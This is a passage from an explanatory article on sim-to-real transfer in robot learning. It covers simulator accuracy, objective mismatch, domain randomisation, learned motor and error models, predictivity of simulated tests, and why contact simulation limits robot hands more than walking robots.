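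The same problem occurred with the robotic fish. In its simulator, thrust depends on the tail's speed, which is proportional to stroke size times frequency. A tiny, fast flutter therefore produces as much thrust as a broad, slow sweep, and a policy with direct control of the motor learned to flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made its strokes smaller and faster. Maloney and colleagues solved this by capping the frequency at the highest value for which they had fitted the simulated forces to the real fish. They expected the fluttering policy to fail in the pool but never tested it there. *ConCent* (2026) applies a similar idea to contact forces, keeping the policy close to the kinds of contact seen in one real demonstration.

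Both projects restricted the policy to fix the problem, which takes less work than making the simulator accurate everywhere. But the agent then can't discover any better way of moving that lies outside the permitted range.

### Errors that do no harm

A simulator can be wrong about values and right about what to do. Suppose it predicts a total reward of 80 for turning left and 60 for turning right, while the real figures are 30 and 20. Both predictions are far too high, but the policy correctly turns left. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, write the condition for a simulator to produce the best real policy as

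$$\arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\text{sim}}(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\text{real}}(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Only the best action has to match. Even when it doesn't, a single wrong choice costs no more than the real difference between the two actions, though a policy that chooses wrongly at every step pays that cost each time.

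The condition is enough for choosing actions, but people also use simulators to decide whether a policy is safe to deploy. A company that wants to know how often its robot will fall needs the predicted rate to be accurate as well.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors an agent can ignore. Many algorithms judge a policy $\pi$ by starting with a rough score $v$ for each state and improving it by looking one step ahead:

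$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Two models of the world are value equivalent for a set of policies and scores if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and score in the set. An agent that plans using only those policies and scores will behave the same way with either model. In the earlier example of a television showing static, a simulator without the static is value equivalent to reality for every score that doesn't depend on the screen.

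Fewer models are acceptable as the agent has more to evaluate. In a world with 100 states and four actions, specifying all the transition probabilities takes 39,600 numbers. If a model has to give correct answers for every policy and 10 independent scores, up to 36,000 of these numbers are still free to vary. With 100 independent scores, none are, so the model must be exact. A simulator for a specialised robot with one narrow task can therefore be wrong about most things, but a general-purpose agent that might pursue any goal needs a much more accurate one.

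Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated tasks, including a maze of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were too small to represent everything. The researchers also see MuZero as a large-scale example of the principle.

Most model builders still aim for accurate predictions, but *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that a more accurate model does not always lead to better control. The paper compared how well 1,000 learned models of the pole-balancing task predicted the next state with how much reward a controller earned by planning with each one. Models that made better predictions on recordings of expert control tended to produce higher rewards, but accuracy on data spread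 across all possible states had no clear relationship with reward. This fits Dann and colleagues' point about where accuracy matters.

Lambert and colleagues then altered the last layer of one model, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's prediction score improved slightly. Because they searched for a harmful change, this shows that such a change exists but not how often one arises by accident.

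Singh found a similar mismatch without looking for a harmful change. Singh took a published neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot and trained 18 copies a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Singh tested the policies in a second simulator, with one robot on flat ground, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere. But *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, also reports that a model's accuracy often doesn't match the quality of the actions chosen with it. Improvements in simulator accuracy are therefore weak evidence that agents trained in simulators are getting better.

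### Tuning a simulator for real performance

If accuracy is the wrong target, one can instead tune the simulator to produce the policy that works best in the real world. Anand and colleagues do this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. The outer loop runs that policy in the real world and adjusts the simulator's settings, such as masses or rewards, so that the next policy will earn more real-world reward.

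The hard part is working out how a change to the simulator would alter the trained policy. Let $\theta$ now stand for the simulator's settings and $\phi$ for the policy's parameters. Training stops when its gradient $g(\phi,\theta)$, the direction in which it would still change the policy, reaches zero. A small change in $\theta$ makes the gradient nonzero again, and the policy has to shift by just enough to cancel it:

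$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}.$$

Real trials show how the real reward changes with $\phi$. Combining the two gives the direction in which to adjust the simulator.

In one demonstration, a policy trained to hold a small drone at a chosen point hovered in the wrong place because the simulator started with half the drone's true mass. After the simulator was tuned, the drone hovered almost perfectly, although the simulated mass was still wrong. The "real" drone was itself a second copy of the simulator with different settings, so the test left out most of what makes reality hard to model. Training the policy further on the "real" drone also reduced the gap. Tuning the simulator also requires real trials, which the simulator was supposed to reduce, so it suits cases where only a few settings matter and real trials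 are practical. A tuned simulator may also work for only one task. A wrong mass that works for hovering could cause a policy to fail when the drone has to lift a load.

Real trials can also make up for a simulator that is too inaccurate to teach the task at all. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that exploring usually takes less precision than succeeding. They trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, and it failed in all six real trials. They then used simulation to train a set of policies that pushed the puck in varied ways, ran these on the real arm, and used the resulting data to teach the arm the task. The arm succeeded in all six trials. The test was small, and the approach depends on mistakes doing little harm, as with a puck on a table.

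## How accurate must a simulator be for its agents to work outside it?

Most projects aim to finish training in simulation and have the policy work on the real machine at the first attempt.

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to make a policy trained in a simulator work on a real robot. Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, or they can accept its errors and train a policy that tolerates them. Making the simulator more accurate is cumbersome and often impossible, while a tolerant policy may perform worse than one trained for the exact robot. Most engineers do some of each.

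### Measuring the real machine

System identification means measuring a real system and adjusting the simulator to match. Engineers send the robot a series of commands and record how its joints move. They then run the same commands in the simulator and search for the settings $\theta$, such as masses and friction, that bring the two recordings closest together:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert q_t^{\text{real}} - q_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big\rVert^2}$$

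Here $q_t$ stands for the joint positions at time $t$.

At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues did this for a five-fingered hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their recordings also exposed a flaw in the simulated hand's structure. The last two joints of each simulated finger bent together, but in the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger before fitting the settings, and performance improved significantly.

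Simulator settings fitted to a robot can become inaccurate as the robot's condition changes. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a robot's motors weaken as its battery voltage drops, and that the drop depends on the load, the temperature and the battery's age. Simulators rarely model any of this, so the fitted settings describe the robot as it was when the data was recorded.

### Training on many versions of the simulator

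With domain randomisation, nobody has to find exactly the right settings. Before each trial, the training program draws a new set of simulator settings $\lambda$ from a distribution $P$. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the best average score:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\big[J_{\lambda}(\pi)\big]$$

Hwangbo and colleagues, for example, estimated the masses and centres of mass of their robot's parts from design files that left out cables and electronics, and they expected errors of up to about 20%. So they trained on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses by up to 15% and the centres of mass by up to two centimetres.

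Someone still has to choose the ranges. Narrow ones may leave reality out, and very wide ones make the task slow to learn or perhaps impossible. Akkaya and colleagues let the training program choose, using a method they call automatic domain randomisation:

1. Start with a single version of the simulator, fitted to the real hand.
2. In some trials, pick one setting, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at the edge of its current range. Draw the other settings at random.
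3. After enough of these trials, average the scores. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that edge outwards a little. If it is below a lower threshold, move the edge inwards.
4. Keep doing this for every setting throughout training.

By the end, the policy was training with gravity anywhere between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8) and with cubes weighing between 36 and 158 grams. A policy that copes with such a range will probably also cope with subtler errors in how the simulated cube falls or slips.

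The team compared the ways of setting the ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to match one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Ranges during training | Training time | Average targets reached, simulation | Average targets reached, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
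| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run, with more computing power | not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, because they had the same network and computing power. They scored almost the same in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real hand. Its simulator covered a wider range of conditions but was no more accurate.

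Manually set ranges can work if engineers keep adjusting them to the robot. An earlier OpenAI policy trained this way averaged 18.8 targets, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after modifying the robot hand.

Randomisation matters at least as much for cameras. The team trained a network on simulated pictures to judge which way the cube was facing. Without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, about as bad as random guessing. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated pictures and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

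### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to simulate than a block because its 26 visible pieces rub against one another, flex slightly and jam if a face is out of line. Akkaya and colleagues thought they had no way to simulate this accurately, so they matched the real cube only roughly and relied on randomising the simulation to make up for the mismatch.

Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, so the policy only had to control the fingers. In most tests, cameras tracked the cube's position, and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. To save labour, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is physically as hard as solving it. The full sequence had 43 steps, of which 26 were quarter-turns of a face and 17 were flips of the whole cube.

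The best policy averaged 26.8 steps before it dropped the cube or got stuck. It completed at least half the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 steps. When the face angles also had to be estimated from camera images, the best policy averaged 12.8 steps and never completed the sequence.

Akkaya and colleagues trained their policies on about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total. The result shows that a policy can learn a delicate task in a crude simulator, but that it can take a huge amount of practice to reach a success rate of only 20%. Accuracy still mattered, since the better model of the fingers improved performance.

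### Working out the real system during use

A policy that has to act the same way in every version of the world must be cautious in all of them. A policy with memory can do better because it can learn about the world it is in from the result of each action. If the cube slides further than expected after a push, the policy can push more gently next time.

OpenAI's policy had such a memory, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Nobody programmed it to estimate friction or weight. To see whether it had learned to do so, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The policy sped up during the trials, from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds for later ones. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. The same happened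 when they suddenly changed the simulated physics, except that the hand also dropped the cube more often.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained a second network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial it did little better than chance, but within ten seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's weight, its accuracy reached only 50% to 60%. They suggest that size matters more than weight when turning a face, so the policy benefits more from tracking size.

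This evidence comes from simulation. The team had the impression that the policy dropped the cube more often early in a trial on the real hand, which would fit the simulation results, but they didn't measure whether it did.

### Learning what the simulator gets wrong

Engineers can also use recordings of the real system to train a model of whatever the simulator gets wrong. In outline, the simulator computes the next state as before, and a correction $g$ adds the error it usually makes in that situation:

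$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

A learned model can also replace one part of the simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues used one for the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. The physics of the robot's rigid limbs is well understood, but its motors are harder to model because they contain springs and their response to a command also depends on delays in the electronics and software. The researchers spent more than a week tuning a hand-written model of the motors, without much success.

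So they recorded data from the real motors instead. For less than four minutes, the robot moved its legs at various speeds while someone pushed it. Recording 12 motors 400 times a second produced more than a million examples. A small neural network learned to predict each motor's torque from its speed and its distance from the commanded position, both at that moment and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. The network then replaced the motors in the simulator.

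Hwangbo and colleagues used the same procedure to train a policy in each of three simulators that differed only in their model of the motors. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure. With the hand-written model, or with idealised motors that respond instantly, it couldn't take a single step without falling.

These results give a rough idea of how accurate this simulator had to be. On movements made by trained policies, the learned model's average error was about 1 newton-metre, or 2.4% of the motors' maximum of 40, while the idealised model's was 5.7, or 14%. The size of the error may not fully explain the failures. The researchers suspect that the failed policies shook the robot's legs violently because their simulators had the delays wrong.

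This is close to an ideal test of whether simulator accuracy is the bottleneck. The researchers changed only the simulator's accuracy, and the robot went from falling over to moving at 1.5 metres per second, beating its previous record of 1.2. Varying the masses of its parts had not made up for the bad motor models. But the inaccuracy was in one component, and four minutes of recording were enough to correct it. The policies kept working for more than three months, while other people used the robot, changed its load by about two kilograms and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

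Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, added corrections for both movement and sensing. Their drone, Swift, raced through seven square gates on a 75-metre lap. It had to work out its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and its estimates were often wrong at high speed. The team trained it in stages:

1. They trained a policy in a detailed simulation of the drone.
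2. They flew the real drone round the track with that policy, while outside cameras measured its exact position. They recorded these measurements along with the drone's own estimates.
3. They fitted one model to the errors in the simulated movement. These were much the same each time, so the model could look up similar moments in the recordings. Errors in the drone's estimates of its position were more random, so a second model gave a spread of likely errors.
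4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. It lost four races because it hit the other drone, four because it hit a gate, and only two because it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues fitted the corrections to one drone on one track. They warn that Swift may fail if the light changes, because its vision system relies on the track looking as it did during training. Human pilots cope with such changes easily. So Swift shows that a simulator can be accurate enough for racing at a drone's limits, but only on a track the team had already flown and measured.

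Apple's 2025 driving project, GIGAFLOW, relied on variety instead of local measurement. A single policy learned to drive by controlling all the cars in a simple simulator, without any recordings of human drivers. It did very well on standard driving benchmarks, including some built from recordings of real traffic. But those benchmarks are also simulations, so the results show that the policy can transfer to other simulators, not how well it would drive on a real road.

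### Does more detailed physics help?

The robot navigation study by Truong and colleagues is the best-known evidence that it may not. In the real office lobby, the policies trained with simplified motion succeeded in all 15 attempts. Policies trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% of attempts if they came from one simulator and 67.7% if they came from another. (The paper also gives a range of 20% to 60%, but in its table those are success rates in a simulated copy of the lobby. The 67.7% is probably a misprint for 66.7%, or 10 attempts out of 15.)

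The result depends on how the researchers divided the work between the policy and a separate controller. Once a second, the policy received a depth image and output a velocity, which specified how fast to move forwards and sideways and how fast to turn. The controller then turned that velocity into leg movements. The simplified simulator didn't model the leg movements. In the detailed one, a controller from earlier research set the forces in the leg joints 240 times a second. On the real robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, the manufacturer's controller moved the legs.

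Boston Dynamics doesn't publish that controller, so nobody could reproduce it in a simulator. The detailed simulator computed the forces on the legs carefully, but for a different controller from the robot's. The simplified simulator assumed only that the robot would go roughly where it was told, which is nearly true with a good commercial controller. It may well have been the more accurate of the two for the decisions this policy had to make.

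The tenfold difference in the amount of training clearly mattered too. Truong and colleagues also tested the policies in a detailed simulator, using the leg controller that the other policies had trained with, and those trained with simplified motion still usually did better. For one robot, they succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the others. Because these tests were in simulation, a mismatch with the real world can't explain the difference.

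More accuracy did help when it concerned something the policy controlled. The researchers took two sets of 6,000 measurements of the difference between Spot's actual and commanded velocity, then added random errors of the same size to the simplified simulator. The new policies still reached every goal. Their score for taking short paths rose from about 83% to 89%, and they needed fewer commands.

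*Streamlined Robot Training*, a summary of the study on the website DeepLearning.AI, notes that the researchers didn't test their approach against end-to-end control, in which a single policy turns camera images into joint movements. Such a policy couldn't learn in a simulator that doesn't model the robot's legs. Truong and colleagues themselves say that walking controllers and skilled handling of objects need high-fidelity simulators. Their robot could do without one because engineers at Boston Dynamics had already solved the problem of walking.

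### Can a simulator predict which policy is best?

Developers also use simulators to choose between policies before trying any of them on a robot. A simulator can be useful for this even if its scores are wrong, provided that it puts the policies in the right order. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging simulators by this standard. They give each policy $i$ a simulated score $s_i$ and a real score $r_i$, and compute the correlation between the two:

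$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

A value near 1 means that policies with higher simulated scores also do better in reality, while a value near 0 means that simulated scores don't predict real performance.

Researchers scanned a room with cardboard obstacles to make a virtual copy, then tested nine navigation policies in both the real room and the copy, for 810 runs in all. With the simulator settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real room varied widely.

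Much of the trouble came from the simulator letting a robot that hit a wall slide along it, as characters do in video games. The policies had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped when it touched something. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation rose to 0.844, its highest value, with sliding turned off and the random errors removed. The errors were meant to make the simulator more realistic, but they probably didn't match the real robot's.

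With these settings, a simulated test that took less than a minute could replace 40 hours of trials on the robot, and it identified the policy that did best in reality. But the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and room on which they report the improvement, so the correlation might be lower for new policies or rooms.

Simulator settings that are good for testing are not necessarily good for training. Of the three policies that saw only colour images, the one trained with sliding on scored 0.61 for efficient navigation on the real robot, while the two trained with sliding off scored 0.33 and 0.44. Those two were also trained with the doubtful random errors, which may be why they scored lower.

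Later work has extended the method to robots that handle objects. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares two kinds of simulated test for policies trained on real demonstrations. Scores on a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so policies that did better on it tended to do worse on real robots. Scores in simulations built to mirror the real set-up had a correlation of 0.895 with real performance.

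Three projects report even closer agreement. The correlation is 0.91 over three tasks in *WorldComposer* (2026) and 0.971 over four tasks in *H2RBench* (2026), for policies trained only on robot data. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials that other researchers had run. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but there were fewer real trials and the result is less certain.

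A high correlation can overstate a simulator's accuracy. If a comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, a simulator can achieve a high correlation just by getting the tasks' relative difficulty right. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the success rates themselves match. If three policies succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in simulation but 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in reality, the correlation is still 1.

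*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) compares success rates directly. A Spot robot searched a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. It found the right object in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, against a published rate of 53.9% in simulated homes. The building and most of the conditions were different, so the closeness of the two figures may be partly luck. The policy also relied on existing vision models and had not been trained in the simulator, so it could not have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The simulated tests had not prepared anyone for some of the failures, such as the two times an operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through a glass wall.

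### An agent that could not cope with a camera

The strongest recent evidence of agents failing outside their simulator comes from a video game. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to play *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. It used three set-ups. In the first, a simulation, the agent received each picture directly from the game program. In the second, the agent watched the screen through a camera, but the game still waited for each move. In the third, the game ran on another computer without waiting, and the agent pressed the keys through an electronic device that imitated a keyboard.

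The researchers scaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and an average human player as 1:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 |
| Simulation | Camera, game waits | 0.01 |
| Simulation | Camera and keyboard, game doesn't wait | 0.02 |
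| Camera, game waits | The same | 0.65 |
| Camera, game waits | The same, picture shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |
| Camera and keyboard, game doesn't wait | The same | 0.49 |
| Camera and keyboard, game doesn't wait | The same, picture shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |

An agent that played a game more than eleven times as well as a person in simulation did almost no better than random when it saw the game through a camera. The rules and the behavior of the ball and paddle were the same as in training, and the game still waited for every move. The camera only made the picture a little darker, blurred and distorted, and a person could still have played from it.

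This is weaker evidence that agents need accurate simulators than it looks, because the shifted pictures suggest that all the agents had learned to play from one exact view and could not cope with any other. The agents that trained with real cameras had never used a simulator, so a sim-to-real gap can't explain why they also collapsed when the researchers moved the picture by five pixels.

Zhou and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm from 2015 and do not mention randomising the pictures. OpenAI's cube-tracking network also failed completely without randomisation but worked well with it, so varying the brightness, blur and position of the picture would probably have helped here too. Nobody has tested that on this set-up yet. The study also covers only one game, with one agent trained in each set-up.

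People keep using simulators because practice in them is much faster. In the experiment, ten million steps took about 7 hours in simulation, 8 days with the camera, and 19 days with the camera and keyboard.

### What separates success from failure

Overall accuracy doesn't explain which of these agents worked. The *Breakout* agent failed completely, even though its simulator had the game's rules exactly right. OpenAI's hand sometimes finished the whole sequence after training on a simulated Rubik's cube that was only roughly accurate.

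It matters more whether the policy was prepared for the specific ways reality differed from its simulator. OpenAI's training covered a wide range of cubes. ANYmal's team measured the motors, and Swift's team measured the errors on the track where it would race. Spot's controller handled the legs, so the navigation policy didn't have to. Blur alone made the *Breakout* agent useless, and the motors' true delays alone did the same to ANYmal's failed policies, because none of these policies had been prepared for the difference it met.

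The required accuracy therefore depends on how much room for error the task leaves. Swift flew close to the limits of its motors, where more cautious flying would have been slower, and it needed corrections fitted to a single track. A robot crossing a lobby at walking pace can correct a bad step a second later. Wider randomisation can make up for some inaccuracy, but it takes more training and may make the policy slower or more cautious.

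It is hard to predict which differences between a simulator and the real world will matter. Kadian and colleagues discovered that sliding mattered by running a real robot in a real room, and ANYmal's designers knew what to record because they already knew that its motors were difficult to model. For these systems, a modest amount of real-world measurement helped more than a general improvement in the simulator would have. That worked because the important errors came from something the engineers could isolate and record, such as a motor, a camera or the air around a drone. This is much harder when the error depends on which object the robot picks up.

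## Why does simulation serve walking robots better than robots that handle objects?

Walking robots and robot hands train in the same simulators, often with the same algorithms. Walking policies now transfer to real robots fairly reliably, but policies for handling objects often fail outside the simulator. The usual explanation is that simulators only roughly approximate contact. Both tasks depend on contact, but the errors disrupt handling objects more than walking.

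### How a physics engine computes contact

When a finger presses on a cup, the atoms of the two surfaces repel each other. Friction comes from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock as the surfaces slide. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can simulate these processes at the scale of a robot. A physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion, imitates only their two visible effects, keeping solid things from passing through each other and making surfaces lose energy when they rub.

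At each time step, the engine first finds pairs of objects that touch or nearly touch. For each pair, it computes the distance $d$ between them (negative if they overlap), the points where they meet, and the direction perpendicular to the surfaces. This is fast for convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows, so engineers often split objects such as mugs into convex pieces. The results are least reliable near sharp edges. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for choosing contact points, none of which was right in every test. Calculating the forces exactly doesn't correct a misplaced contact point.

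The engine then solves for the forces. Let $f_n$ be the push at right angles to the surfaces, $v_n$ the speed at which they are separating at the end of the step, and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. The rule against overlap is

$$0 \le \frac{d}{\Delta t} + v_n \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that at least one of the two quantities must be zero. Either the surfaces end the step apart and exert no force, or they end it exactly touching and may push on each other but never pull.

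Friction acts along the surface, with a force $f_t$ that can't exceed a fixed multiple of the push:

$$\lVert f_t \rVert \le \mu f_n.$$

The coefficient $\mu$ is low for slippery surfaces and high for rough ones. The permitted forces, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone called the friction cone. If a force inside the cone is enough to prevent sliding, the contact sticks. Otherwise it slides, and friction acts at its maximum value directly against the motion.

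Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram cup, each pressing with 5 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5, friction can support up to 5 newtons, and the cup weighs only 2.9 newtons, so it doesn't slip. If the real $\mu$ is 0.25, friction can support only 2.5 newtons and the cup falls.

The engine has to solve for all the contacts together, because a push at one fingertip changes the motion at the others. It also has to work out which contacts will stick and which will slide as part of the solution. Beker and colleagues note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve the exact problem in a reasonable time as the number of contacts grows. Most engines therefore solve an easier problem.

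### Where the shortcuts depart from real surfaces

One shortcut replaces the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid, which makes friction up to 41% stronger along the pyramid's diagonals than along its axes. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) compared the methods in *Contact Models in Robotics*, and the pyramid made a simulated cube veer sideways when it should have slid straight. According to *Rigid Collision Resolution*, part of the documentation for the simulator Genesis, more sides would reduce this effect but take more computing.

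Two widely used engines, MuJoCo and Drake, keep the round cone but drop a term from the equations. The simplified problem has a single best solution that standard methods find quickly. However, the simplification also makes a sliding object lift off the surface, to a height of about $\mu$ times its speed times the time step. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, a sliding cube started to bounce. This error matters much more for fast sliding than for a slow slip in a grip. With $\mu$ at 0.4 and steps of one millisecond, the false gap is 0.4 millimetres at a speed of one metre per second, but only 0.004 millimetres for an object slipping through a robot's fingers at one centimetre per second.

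Engines also soften contacts by making every surface slightly springy. When several contacts share a load, many combinations of forces can produce the same motion, and the calculation may become unstable. Softening gives it one stable answer but lets objects sink into each other a little. Real materials are springy too, but Le Lidec and colleagues point out that MuJoCo's softness is set to help the calculation, with "no physical purpose". Drake sets it in a more physical way. MuJoCo also softens friction, so a contact that should hold still can creep. A cup might slowly slide out of a simulated hand when the same grip would hold it in reality.

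Once two objects overlap, the engine has to separate them. Doing this in one step can throw them apart, so the engine in many simulators removes only a fraction of the overlap at each step. The fraction is an engineering choice. In Newton, a simulator that can use MuJoCo's solver, users can specify the stiffness and damping of each material. If they don't, a steel spoon and a sponge get the same default response, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page.

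The overlaps can be large for work with fingers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands. One surveyed project, on two-handed grasps, rejected any grasp with more than 1.5 millimetres of total overlap, and overlap was still the main reason its grasps failed.

Even so, *CLASH* (2026) holds that modern simulators generally give a useful approximation of how objects move after a collision, and that engineers can correct this approximation with real data.

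### Cloth, rope, liquid and touch

These methods assume rigid objects. Only 12 numbers are needed to describe a rigid object's position, orientation and motion, however complicated its shape. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 15,000. Someone also has to measure how each fabric bends and stretches, and a camera captures only the outermost layer of a crumpled towel. Because the towel can fold onto itself, the engine has to check for contact between any two parts of it. Rope has the same problem, and knots depend on friction at many such contacts. Liquid is even harder to simulate because it splits and merges, and a splash is chaotic.

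Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained on rigid objects may behave unexpectedly with soft ones. Few researchers who train robot hands have worked with soft objects, and Abuelsamen names only one method for them among the 113. Part of the reason is probably the computation needed to simulate soft objects, which also held back the rover's particle simulation.

Touch sensors are hard to simulate for a different reason. They measure the forces at a contact or the dent it makes in a soft skin, the quantities that physics engines approximate most crudely. An engine can predict an object's motion correctly from the wrong forces. Le Lidec and colleagues found that some solvers gave a cube on a plane sideways forces at its corners that cancelled out, as if something were stretching the cube. The cube moved correctly, but simulated touch sensors at its corners would have registered forces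 that a real cube might not produce.

Designers can avoid some of this by using less of what a sensor measures. Abuelsamen describes a hand that rotates objects without a camera, using 16 sensors that detect only whether something is touching them. Simulating whether a finger touches something is easier than simulating how hard it presses, but a robot with such sensors can't measure whether its grip is too weak.

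### A floor and a hammer

A simulator can treat a hard floor as a fixed surface because the floor barely moves when a robot steps on it. Most of what moves is the robot's own body, which its makers can weigh and measure once. Four minutes of recordings were enough to correct ANYmal's simulated motors because the robot uses the same motors everywhere. A walking robot can also make up for a small slip with its next step.

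A hammer in a hand moves whenever the fingers do, but the fingers can only push on it, and they do so at several points at once. Abuelsamen cites the roboticist Antonio Bicchi's observation that a multi-fingered hand usually has many more contact forces than motors, so it can't control all of them. A robot's weight presses its feet onto the floor, which increases the friction that keeps them from slipping. Nothing similar presses a hammer into a grip, so the policy has to control how hard the fingers squeeze. The hand also hides part of the hammer from the camera. The next object may be a spoon or a sponge whose weight and friction nobody has measured.

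Varying the simulated objects during training helps with this, as it did with OpenAI's cube. But a policy that must hold any cup without knowing its friction will tend to squeeze hard and may crush a paper cup.

The contrast has exceptions, since gravel moves under a robot's feet and a firmly gripped hammer moves almost as if it were part of the hand. Errors in simulated contact matter most when an object slides, rolls or pivots during the task, as a pen does when someone turns it in their fingers.

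### The awkward grip

Lee gives hammering a nail as an example of a task that simulation handles badly. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) studied this task in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. Their simulated hand, which had 24 joints, had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board. The nail's position varied, and its friction could resist up to 15 newtons of force.

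When the policy earned a reward only for a fully driven nail, it never learned, because random movements never drove one. With added rewards for intermediate progress, it reached a 90% success rate after 448 rounds of practice, each with 200 two-second attempts, or about 50 hours on a single robot. It held the hammer in what the researchers call an "unnatural grasp".

Rajeswaran and colleagues also recorded 25 demonstrations by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset and a sensor glove, and first trained a policy to imitate them. That policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. They then continued training it by trial and error, adding a pull towards the demonstrations that faded as the policy improved. This version was rewarded only for finishing the task, reached 90% after the equivalent of 6.1 hours, and moved much more like a person.

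The demonstrations also seem to have made policies more robust. In a separate task, which involved moving a ball to a target, the researchers changed the ball's size and weight after training. The policy trained without demonstrations performed badly after these changes, and the one trained with them did much better.

The study doesn't support treating the awkward grip as evidence of poor simulation, as people sometimes do. Both policies trained in the same simulator, so its physics can't explain the difference between them. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the grip to the difficulty of writing a reward that captures what people know about hammering. In this case, 25 demonstrations cut the practice needed by a factor of eight without any change to the simulator.

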